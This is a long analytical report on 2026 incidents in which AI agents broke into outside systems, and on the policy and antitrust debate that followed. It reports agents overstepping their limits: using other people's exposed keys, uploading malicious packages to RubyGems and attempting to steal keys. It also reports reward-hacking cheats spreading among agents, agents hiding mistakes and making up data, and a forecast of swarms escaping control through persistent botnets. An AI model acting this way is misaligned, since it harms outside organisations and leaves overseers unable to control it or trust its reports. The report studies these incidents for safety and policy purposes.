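Kenneth DeGraff, another researcher, found activity closer to an intrusion. Agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics website. DeGraff also traced some of the activity to Vanderbilt University, where the agents requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times. In the process, they left their FBI queries and one person's access key in a log that anyone could read.

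The researchers stressed that the agents had only got around restrictions on automated visitors and had not hacked a private FBI database. The statistics were public, and almost anyone could have obtained a key to them. But the keys the agents used belonged to other people, and an agent that treats any key it finds as its own could do much more damage with a key to something private.

The researchers believe this was a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Its agents had permission to browse the web, whereas the July agents had to escape from a sandbox first. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions about the new sites.

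### The attack on RubyGems

RubyGems distributes packages of Ruby code to developers around the world. On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI's agents had attacked the service four months earlier. They credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, with first noticing that agents had probably uploaded packages there.

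The earliest package dates from 5 May. On 11 and 12 May agents submitted more than 2,000 packages, and RubyGems stopped accepting new users. A member of its security team called the submissions a "major malicious attack". RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious packages the next day and reopened registration on 16 May. Agents uploaded five more packages later that month and another 83 on 18 June.

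Security companies were puzzled in May because the packages were collecting already public information. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists meeting calendars and agendas from Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark councils in London. A research task explains this better than ordinary crime, because a thief would have little use for a council's agenda.

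Besides collecting agendas, the agents ran their own code on a website that hosts documentation for Ruby packages, and they tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a flaw that nobody had reported. Such a key may let its holder publish software under the owner's name. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the theft succeeded. RubyGems fixed the flaw more than two months later, after someone else had found it. Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that one agent had labelled its own code a "malicious crawler". At least one of the agents could therefore recognise what it was doing.

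The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was circumstantial at first. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and a detection program classified the samples it received as entirely AI-written. Anyone who wanted to blame OpenAI could have faked both. The overlap with the German wiki is harder to fake, because the RubyGems agents were fetching 49 of the same files as the wiki agents in June, months before anyone had written publicly about the wiki.

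OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved and said their tasks were benign. The tasks probably were benign, but the attempted theft is no less serious. RubyGems said it could not tell who had written the packages. OpenAI has the transcripts that could show why the agents tried to steal keys and whether they got any.

### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident until after outsiders had revealed it. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had learned of it weeks before 4 September and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face incident.

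The wiki's visitor records suggest that some OpenAI staff knew much earlier. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited the site on 21 June, 75 days before the story broke. The agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, but stopped on 22 June, except for a brief return on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited the site. Von Arx and colleagues conclude that OpenAI discovered the site and probably shut the activity down. The timing supports this conclusion but doesn't show how senior the staff who knew were.

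OpenAI had at least two good opportunities to disclose the wiki incident. It did not mention the wiki in its technical report of 26 August. Mowshowitz writes that it also left the incident out of its 31 August reply to members of Congress, who had asked about other cases. He calls this a cover-up. Pat Ryan, one of the members, said that the company had refused to answer the question (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*).

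A spokesperson said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that attack. This is a fair defence of the technical report, since Von Arx and colleagues also think the swarms were separate, but not of the reply to Congress, because the question was about other cases.

Four people told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the internal investigation. OpenAI said claims about its legal team were false. The late disclosure is well established, but the claim that executives deliberately suppressed the story depends largely on anonymous sources.

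OpenAI also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and that no American law required disclosure. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. If the case counted as a serious incident and the 15 days began on 21 June, the deadline was 6 July.

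Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. A public scandal in late June might well have stopped the company from resuming its hacking tests on 7 July without better monitoring. But on 27 June OpenAI staff traced an alert about unusual network activity to the company's evaluations and decided to let the run continue, so OpenAI might also have gone ahead with the July tests after disclosing the wiki incident.

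Willison sees only two explanations for OpenAI's even longer silence about RubyGems. Either the company could not find the attack in its own records, even after Hugging Face and the wiki had shown it what to look for, or it knew about the attack and chose not to tell the victim. The first would raise more concern about OpenAI's ability to oversee its agents, and the second about its openness.

### Hacking tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

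Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

The error explains how Claude could reach real systems, but it does not fully excuse what the models did. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported a separate case, which is not among these four.

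An actor who smashes a window after being told that a house is a film set has made an honest mistake, but it stops being one if the actor carries on after a frightened family appears. Anthropic thinks its models did something like this by continuing despite signs that the systems were real. The cases don't show whether the models would have stopped if they had accepted that the systems were real.

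This problem may get harder as models become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's cases suggest that a model that wrongly believes it is in a test may do things to real organisations that it would otherwise refuse to do. Researchers usually worry about the opposite danger, that a model will behave better than usual when it suspects a test. Clear instructions seem to help, since Astra almost never attacked outside targets in AISI's tests once its instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet.

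Meta and Google had similar incidents, reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026). Both companies confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. The Google case shows that even a developer with long experience of running secure networks can fail to contain a test. These incidents resemble Anthropic's in their setting but may have had different causes.

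### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's own list

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable, given how little damage followed and how long the government was unaware of the breach.

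On 16 September OpenAI began to publish incidents itself. It disclosed six that day, along with a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first cases under a disclosure framework that OpenAI had promised after the wiki story, and in one of them an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

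Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describes the six incidents OpenAI disclosed as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, and ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) refers to "unexpected or concerning behavior". Dishonesty of this kind is worrying, particularly in a model whose developer relies on its written reasoning to supervise it. But Bensinger and Seetharaman counted the six among the attacks in which models had broken out and hacked other companies. Counting them this way overstates how often agents attack outsiders.

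By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). The 19 cases include several kinds of misbehaviour, not just intrusions. The total also can't be used to rank OpenAI against its competitors, because a company that looks harder for misbehaviour and publishes more of it will seem worse.

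The dates also don't show that agents behaved better after June. The public learned of the wiki two months after its last posts, and of RubyGems four months after the main attack. With delays that long, many incidents from August or September would still have been unknown in mid-October.

| Case | What went wrong | Took place (2026) | Became known | Model | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Unauthorised messages, attempts to tamper with the site | 24 May to 2 July | 4 September | OpenAI agents, model not named | Thousands of unwanted posts |
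| Other websites | Mostly unauthorised messages, some use of other people's keys | At least May to July | By 9 September | Agents attributed to OpenAI | Heavy traffic, one key exposed in a public log |
| RubyGems | Attack on an outsider | 5 May to 18 June | 11 September | OpenAI agents, model not named | Registration closed for four days, attempted theft of keys |
| Medicare portal | Breach of an outsider's system | June | Government told in September | An OpenAI agent | Minor, according to the prime minister |
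| Anthropic's four cases | Tests connected to the internet by mistake, then attacks | By 9 September | 30 July to 9 September | Claude models, including Mythos 5 | Break-ins, one malicious package in a public repository |
| Meta | Break-in during a test | By August | August | A Meta model | Entry into one company's systems |
| Google | Break-ins during tests | By September | September | Gemini | Entry into three companies' systems |

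### How cheating spreads between agents

The wiki's records show agents copying one another, but not how much difference the copying made, because agents working on similar tasks might have found the same tricks separately. To find out, a researcher has to control what each agent sees.

Sumer Vaid did this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, published on 23 November 2026. The study consists of 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the plans before the results came in, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result.

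Vaid took agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone and let them see a teammate cheat successfully. After that, 94% cheated too. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and agents that had started cheating also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results help explain why activity on the wiki could grow so quickly. As a rough illustration, suppose each agent that sees a cheat has a 44% chance of adopting it. A cheater with two neighbours would convert fewer than one agent on average, so the cheat would tend to die out. With three neighbours, it would convert about 1.3, and the cheat would spread. On a public message board every reader is a neighbour, so a single post can reach hundreds of agents. The real chance of adoption would vary from case to case, but the number of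 agents that can see one another's work clearly has a large effect on whether cheating spreads.

The weak effect of rejection also fits what happened in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had a cheat but expected the grader to reject it, so they looked for a better one. If Vaid's result holds outside the laboratory, a developer can't rely on a good grader to stop cheating once agents have seen it. Keeping agents from reading one another's messages would be more effective, although OpenAI had tried that too. Wiping a message board may not stop agents that have already read it.

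Vaid's experiments do not explain how the first agent came to break the rules, or why agents moved from cheating to attacking other organisations. An agent that readily cheats by copying a test answer might still refuse to steal a stranger's key, because the theft harms someone outside the test. Some agents in July did refuse on ethical grounds, even though the agents around them were cheating. Vaid also could not test the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

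A wrongly connected test and a model that pursued its task recklessly are enough to explain Anthropic's four incidents, even if no agent ever saw another one cheat.

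## 12 September: Dario Amodei's plan and the other chief executives' replies

On Saturday 12 September, the day after the RubyGems attack became public, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a piece of nearly 4,000 words, on his personal website. He set out a plan for slowing AI development and forecast what might happen otherwise. By 14 September the heads of xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all endorsed at least part of the plan.

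### Earlier calls to pause or slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it and launched xAI less than four months later.

Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about technical research, but it applies less well to politics. One benefit Amodei now expects from a slower pace is time for the public to decide how to use AI, and legislators could have started on that in 2023 without better models.

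By June 2026 Amodei was complaining that political institutions were too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), describes his main proposal as regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Outside testers would check the largest models for dangers such as loss of control and help with bioweapons, and the government could block an unsafe release. These rules would have restricted which models companies could release, but not how fast they built them.

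In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, several people in the industry began to talk about the pace of AI development. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for "urgent action" in the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. Altman said on a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities. He called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

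The phrase in Amodei's title comes from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that lab employees published on 28 July. Amodei signed it. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including that of Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

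The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Some of them thought it already was. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said the labs had to coordinate to survive it. In September Amodei publicly took the same position as the signatories, but did not treat the need to slow down as hypothetical.

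### The two reasons and the three steps

Amodei's first reason is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. He writes that companies should pursue this recursive self-improvement very carefully, "if at all". He told CBS News that weekend that the speed of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*).

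The second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's phrase "fanatically devoted collective" fits some of the messages METR published much better than others. He also says the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task. That is true in the narrow sense that Hugging Face was not part of the test, but the agents recklessly attacked it to learn how to pass.

His argument is stronger when he says the attack is not OpenAI's problem alone. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wants every leading developer to act as if the attack had happened to it.

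The plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

The first step is to embed outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, in each company. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Assessing training goes beyond what METR could do at OpenAI in August, when the agreed questions excluded how training had produced the agents' behaviour. Amodei presents this step as the one that would allow any later promise about speed to be verified.

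In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. He says these forms of coordination will need government support.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable. Amodei (2026) later described this step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls.

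Only the first step of Amodei's plan bound anyone on 12 September. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators at once, whatever its competitors did, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other leading companies. The same day, Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, also called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, with power to block unsafe ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that she asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries such as China.

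Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, outside evaluators would confirm that they had, and progress would "still seem fast". However, having an evaluator at Anthropic does not itself slow research, and the plan had no effect on the speed of any company's research on the day it appeared. The essay named no rate that Anthropic would keep to, and Amodei first offered figures in the second essay, in November.

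### What a year or two would buy

Amodei's answer to the question he asked about 2023 is that researchers can now study AI's faults directly, because current models can deceive, cheat and hack. He calls the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that if slowing down gave companies an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

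His comparison with bacteria creates a difficulty, because if researchers could learn little about the models of 2026 from the simpler ones of 2023, they may also learn little about a superintelligent model from today's. Amodei could reply that an agent that already breaks into other companies' computers is a much better guide to future dangers than a chatbot was. That is probably right about hacking, but less certain for faults that appear only in systems able to outwit the people studying them.

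The essay also leaves open how much companies would have to slow down to gain that year or two, which depends on how close models are to the critical level. If models would reach that level in *T* months at the present pace, gaining *g* extra months requires development to run at *T*/(*T* + *g*) of that pace.

| Months to the critical level at today's pace | Pace needed to gain one year | Pace needed to gain two years |
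|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 20% |
| 12 | 50% | 33% |
| 24 | 67% | 50% |
| 36 | 75% | 60% |

Amodei does not define the critical level. If it is the point at which a swarm could take over the internet, he puts it 6 to 12 months away, and the first two rows apply. Halving the pace would be less drastic than it sounds. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had nearly doubled in speed, so half speed would return the company to roughly its pace of 2024 and 2025, which few people thought was slow.

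Slowing to a fifth of the present pace, however, would mean progress at less than 40% of the earlier rate, and a company moving that slowly would find it hard to persuade investors that progress still seemed fast. The closer Amodei thinks the danger is, the harder it is to gain the time he wants by pacing alone.

### Could a swarm take over the internet by September 2027?

Amodei worried that "in 6–12 months" a swarm like July's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Counting from the essay's publication, the period he gave runs from March to September 2027.

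He gave no probability, and his claim is about what a swarm could do, so an uneventful summer in 2027 would not prove him wrong. Researchers could partly test the claim by having agents attack large simulated networks defended by people. Meanwhile, readers can examine the forecast's assumptions.

Its assumption about capability is the easiest to accept. If METR's estimate of the current speed is right, AI would progress as much in 6 to 12 months as it used to in 11 to 23. Hacking tasks are also well specified, in that a program can check whether the attack worked. OpenAI already could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability.

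Attackers have also built large botnets with much less skill. In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, mostly by trying factory passwords, and knocked several of the world's best-known websites offline for hours.

The damage Amodei describes would still be on a new scale. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a self-spreading program that Russian military hackers released in 2017, cost about $10 billion, and commentators often call it the most destructive cyberattack in history. "Hundreds of billions" is at least twenty times that. "The entire internet" is hard to take literally, because the internet consists of billions of devices running very different software. But a swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without controlling most of the internet, if it reached the companies that others depend on for payments, cloud computing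 or software updates.

The forecast also assumes that a stronger swarm would be about as misaligned as the July one. The evidence for this is mixed. Astra did far better than Sol in OpenAI's planted-flag test, and the safeguards in OpenAI's products seem to prevent most attacks on outside systems. But the July agents ran on an internal research model without those safeguards. Developers will keep running such models, and a serious mistake by just one of them would be enough for Amodei's scenario.

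The swarm would need a reason to spread so widely. In July the agents were searching for information about a grader, which most of the world's computers don't have. Many of them also sought shared infrastructure or credentials, so a swarm might collect machines because they are useful for almost any task. That could produce a large botnet, but one covering the whole internet is less likely because at some point more machines stop helping. A swarm that someone ordered to cause as much damage as possible would not have that limit, but Amodei lists misuse as a separate risk from loss of control.

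The forecast looks weakest on defence, mainly because of the word "persistent". A frontier model needs racks of specialised processors, so it cannot run on hijacked cameras and home computers. The agents directing a botnet would have to stay in their developer's data centre, where the developer can switch them off, or copy themselves to another. To persist, a swarm would have to steal the model and enough computing power to run it, or leave behind simpler programs that spread on their own, as NotPetya did.

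But developers can only switch off what they have noticed. OpenAI let the June run continue despite an alert, and seems to have missed the activity on the German wiki for four weeks. The NotPetya malware, by comparison, did most of its damage within hours.

A takeover of the whole internet by September 2027 seems unlikely, because alignment and defence would both have to fail at the same time, each on a far larger scale than in July. A swarm causing the costliest cyberattack so far is much easier to imagine. Amodei's argument for slowing down would be nearly as strong if he had predicted only such an attack.

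### What the other chief executives said

Musk replied first, writing "Dario is right" on X. He did not say whether xAI would slow down or admit evaluators. Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, which gives Musk a reason to stay on good terms with Amodei. Signing the 2023 letter did not keep Musk from starting an AI company, which is another reason to read little into his endorsement.

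OpenAI had already paused much of its model development for two weeks in August to strengthen its security, and on 9 September it said that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. That week Altman told a companywide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing its most advanced work alongside other labs, though he warned that some of them might not agree. Bloomberg reported the remarks on 11 September, and Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) reproduces a summary by Reuters. The "message to staff" of 11 September therefore seems to have been spoken at this meeting, and its date is that of the report.

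On 12 September Altman went further in a post on X, which *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes in full. He agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", promised that "we will do the same", and said more details would follow soon. He did not say what OpenAI would do to pace the frontier.

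Hassabis also replied on X, writing that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was the last of the five. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reports that he supported embedded evaluators. He also backed deliberate pacing and said that superintelligence was not worth pursuing unless it stayed under human control and helped humanity, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. But he also called for wider access to AI, control for businesses over their own data, and governance by more than a few companies. With the last demand, he politely disagreed with any plan that lets the leading developers set the pace of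 AI. His demands also suit Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses that worry about their data.

| Chief executive | Date (September 2026) | Form | Position on pace | Own commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | 12 | Essay | Slow down, no rate given | Embedded evaluators, at once |
| Musk, xAI | 12 | Post on X | "Dario is right" | None reported |
| Altman, OpenAI | Reported on 11 | Remarks at a staff meeting | Open to slowing with other labs | None reported |
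| Altman, OpenAI | 12 | Post on X | Agrees with Amodei | Evaluators, details to follow |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | By 13 | Post on X | "Direction is correct" | None reported |
| Nadella, Microsoft | By 14 | Public response | Backs deliberate pacing | None reported |

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement between competing labs. It was particularly unusual for Altman and Amodei, who, as Reece remarks, do not agree on much. But press accounts of that weekend describe separate statements and mention no joint text. Nobody set a common limit, a date or a penalty. All five leaders approved of the general direction, and two of the five companies promised to let evaluators in.

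The employees' letter of July was closer to a shared text, since people from rival labs had signed it. But its request was to the government, and signing it committed no company to anything.

At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against one and urged developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells the processors that AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

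But moving fast does not always speed up progress. If OpenAI had stopped the June test when its staff saw the alert, it might have lost a few days instead of the two weeks it lost in August.

### Whether the plan fits the danger

Some critics thought the plan served Anthropic. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote on X that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in his own company. None of the three steps mentions open models, which anyone can download and run. Common safety standards could still heavily burden their developers, who cannot monitor or withdraw a model once other people have copies. Small developers may also be unable to afford a team of evaluators.

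Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks every part of the plan happens to benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. His most specific objection is to the comparison with banks. Supervisors can work inside a bank because the law puts them there and the bank fears large fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

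Karpf argues that pay is part of the problem. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff to eventually apply for those jobs. Paying evaluators the same, he says, would require money from people invested in the company's success. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

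In his essay, Amodei asks governments to make evaluators compulsory, and Heck asked the same day for a law that could block models, so Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. But Karpf's description is largely right until such a law exists. In August OpenAI limited the period METR could examine and at first supplied only part of the records. METR noticed the gap and got a much fuller set, and in November it publicly questioned whether Anthropic had stayed below its own safety threshold. An evaluator without legal power can still embarrass the company it examines, provided that the company lets it publish.

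Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, wrote that it was "not clear" to him that the measures would reduce the risk Amodei described. He cited Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by one lab would only "change who the front-runner is". By that reasoning, Anthropic's commitment cannot achieve much until other companies follow.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, repeats a sharper comparison from his first reaction to the essay. He describes a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. Amodei, he writes, proposes slowing to about 50, but the driver needs to stop.

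The comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks that going over the edge is likely at any speed. A driver who slows down has longer to see the edge and brake. Amodei expects pacing to help in a similar way, because he believes developers can use the time to learn where the dangers are. If he is wrong, and alignment research does not improve much in a year or two, companies would reach the same edge a little later. Häggström's objection therefore depends on whether alignment research will make enough progress, which nobody could settle in September.

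The timetable is a more immediate weakness. Evaluators could have helped with several of the summer's failures. An independent evaluator on OpenAI's staff channels might have objected when the company let the June test run on, and one whose job was to report incidents would have had no reason to keep quiet about the German wiki. But evaluators could not have watched the agents closely enough to stop them unaided. METR needed AI to read the July transcripts even weeks afterwards, and a report made once a swarm is already attacking comes late.

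The second and third steps would limit the pace of development, which would reduce the danger more directly. Amodei said the second needed help from governments and the third might not be possible. By his forecast, there were six to twelve months left for both steps.

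## Whether competing companies may and would slow down together

Amodei's second step, in which companies agree on how fast AI may progress, could break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and companies that agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less than competition would.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause might well count as an output limit. The paper appeared in June, after Anthropic had raised the idea of a joint pause.

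That outcome isn't certain. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court stated the usual rule against output limits but weighed the restrictions' effects on competition under the rule of reason, because teams have to agree on some things for games to happen. AI companies could argue that a dangerous technology also needs some common rules.

But safety has been a poor defence in the past. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies.

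Agreements to hold back innovation can also break the law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. A court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because they would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than one that protected the public, but their agreement would still limit competition.

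### Safer ways to cooperate

A company that slows down by itself runs little legal risk, because section 1 applies only to agreements. Shared safety standards are easier to defend than an agreed limit on how fast companies develop models. If companies agree on how to test a model for hacking ability, each can still build as fast as it likes and compete to pass the test. The risk grows if the standard sets when companies must stop work, or if large companies write it so that smaller ones cannot meet it.

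Felstead discusses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If the companies promise one another to do this, they risk per se treatment. If each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.

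A law that required developers to stop at a given level of capability would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Informal encouragement from officials would not do the same. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. A favourable reply describes only what the department intends to do. It does not bind courts, and customers and state attorneys general could still sue. In February 2026 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, asked for public comments on new general guidance about collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group,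 welcomed the inquiry and argued that such collaboration can strengthen competition, especially in AI.

Congress could give stronger protection. An article on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, suggested safe harbours for safety work, or a new law modelled on the existing antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies already have more room than the debate implies. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. Companies therefore have good reason to start sharing safety research without waiting for Congress, but a joint limit on speed is much harder to fit into existing law.

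### OpenAI's question and the official reaction

OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could violate antitrust law, according to *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026). Hof had already written on 11 September, linking to a WIRED report, that Altman wanted other companies to slow down too if the government said this was not an antitrust problem.

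Amodei wrote in his essay that the government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations might let companies compare safety failures, but it would not obviously cover the limits on progress he also wanted them to agree on.

Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies earlier in the year, during work on the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

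The Trump administration's first public reaction was hostile. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration also called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Neither remark answered OpenAI's legal question, but a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from both that they should not expect leniency.

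### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) in federal court in northern California. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through the public statements of 12 September, that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The article does not list Microsoft, whose chief executive endorsed the plan by 14 September, as a defendant.

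The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if safety were left to private agreements between powerful companies. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. They argue that governments should set binding safety rules, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*. When the first reports appeared, the suit was a proposed class action and no judge had ruled on its claims.

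The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove an agreement, because courts do not infer one merely from competitors behaving alike. Several executives endorsed a competitor's proposal on the same day, which is better evidence than silent imitation, and Altman's "we will do the same" sounds like accepting an offer. But Altman was promising to admit evaluators, and none of the four executives specified a limit on the pace of AI development. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the statements made their subscriptions worse or less valuable.

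Even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from cooperating. A company that loses pays three times the damage it caused, and Felstead points out that a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation it could take to find out whether an agreement was legal.

### Why each company has a reason to race

Even if the law allowed a joint slowdown, each company would be tempted to cheat. In July, Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating.

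In an invented example, two equal companies compete for customers worth 100 points in total. If both move at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also raises the risk of a disaster, so for each company that races, both lose an expected 20 points.

| | Company B slows | Company B races |
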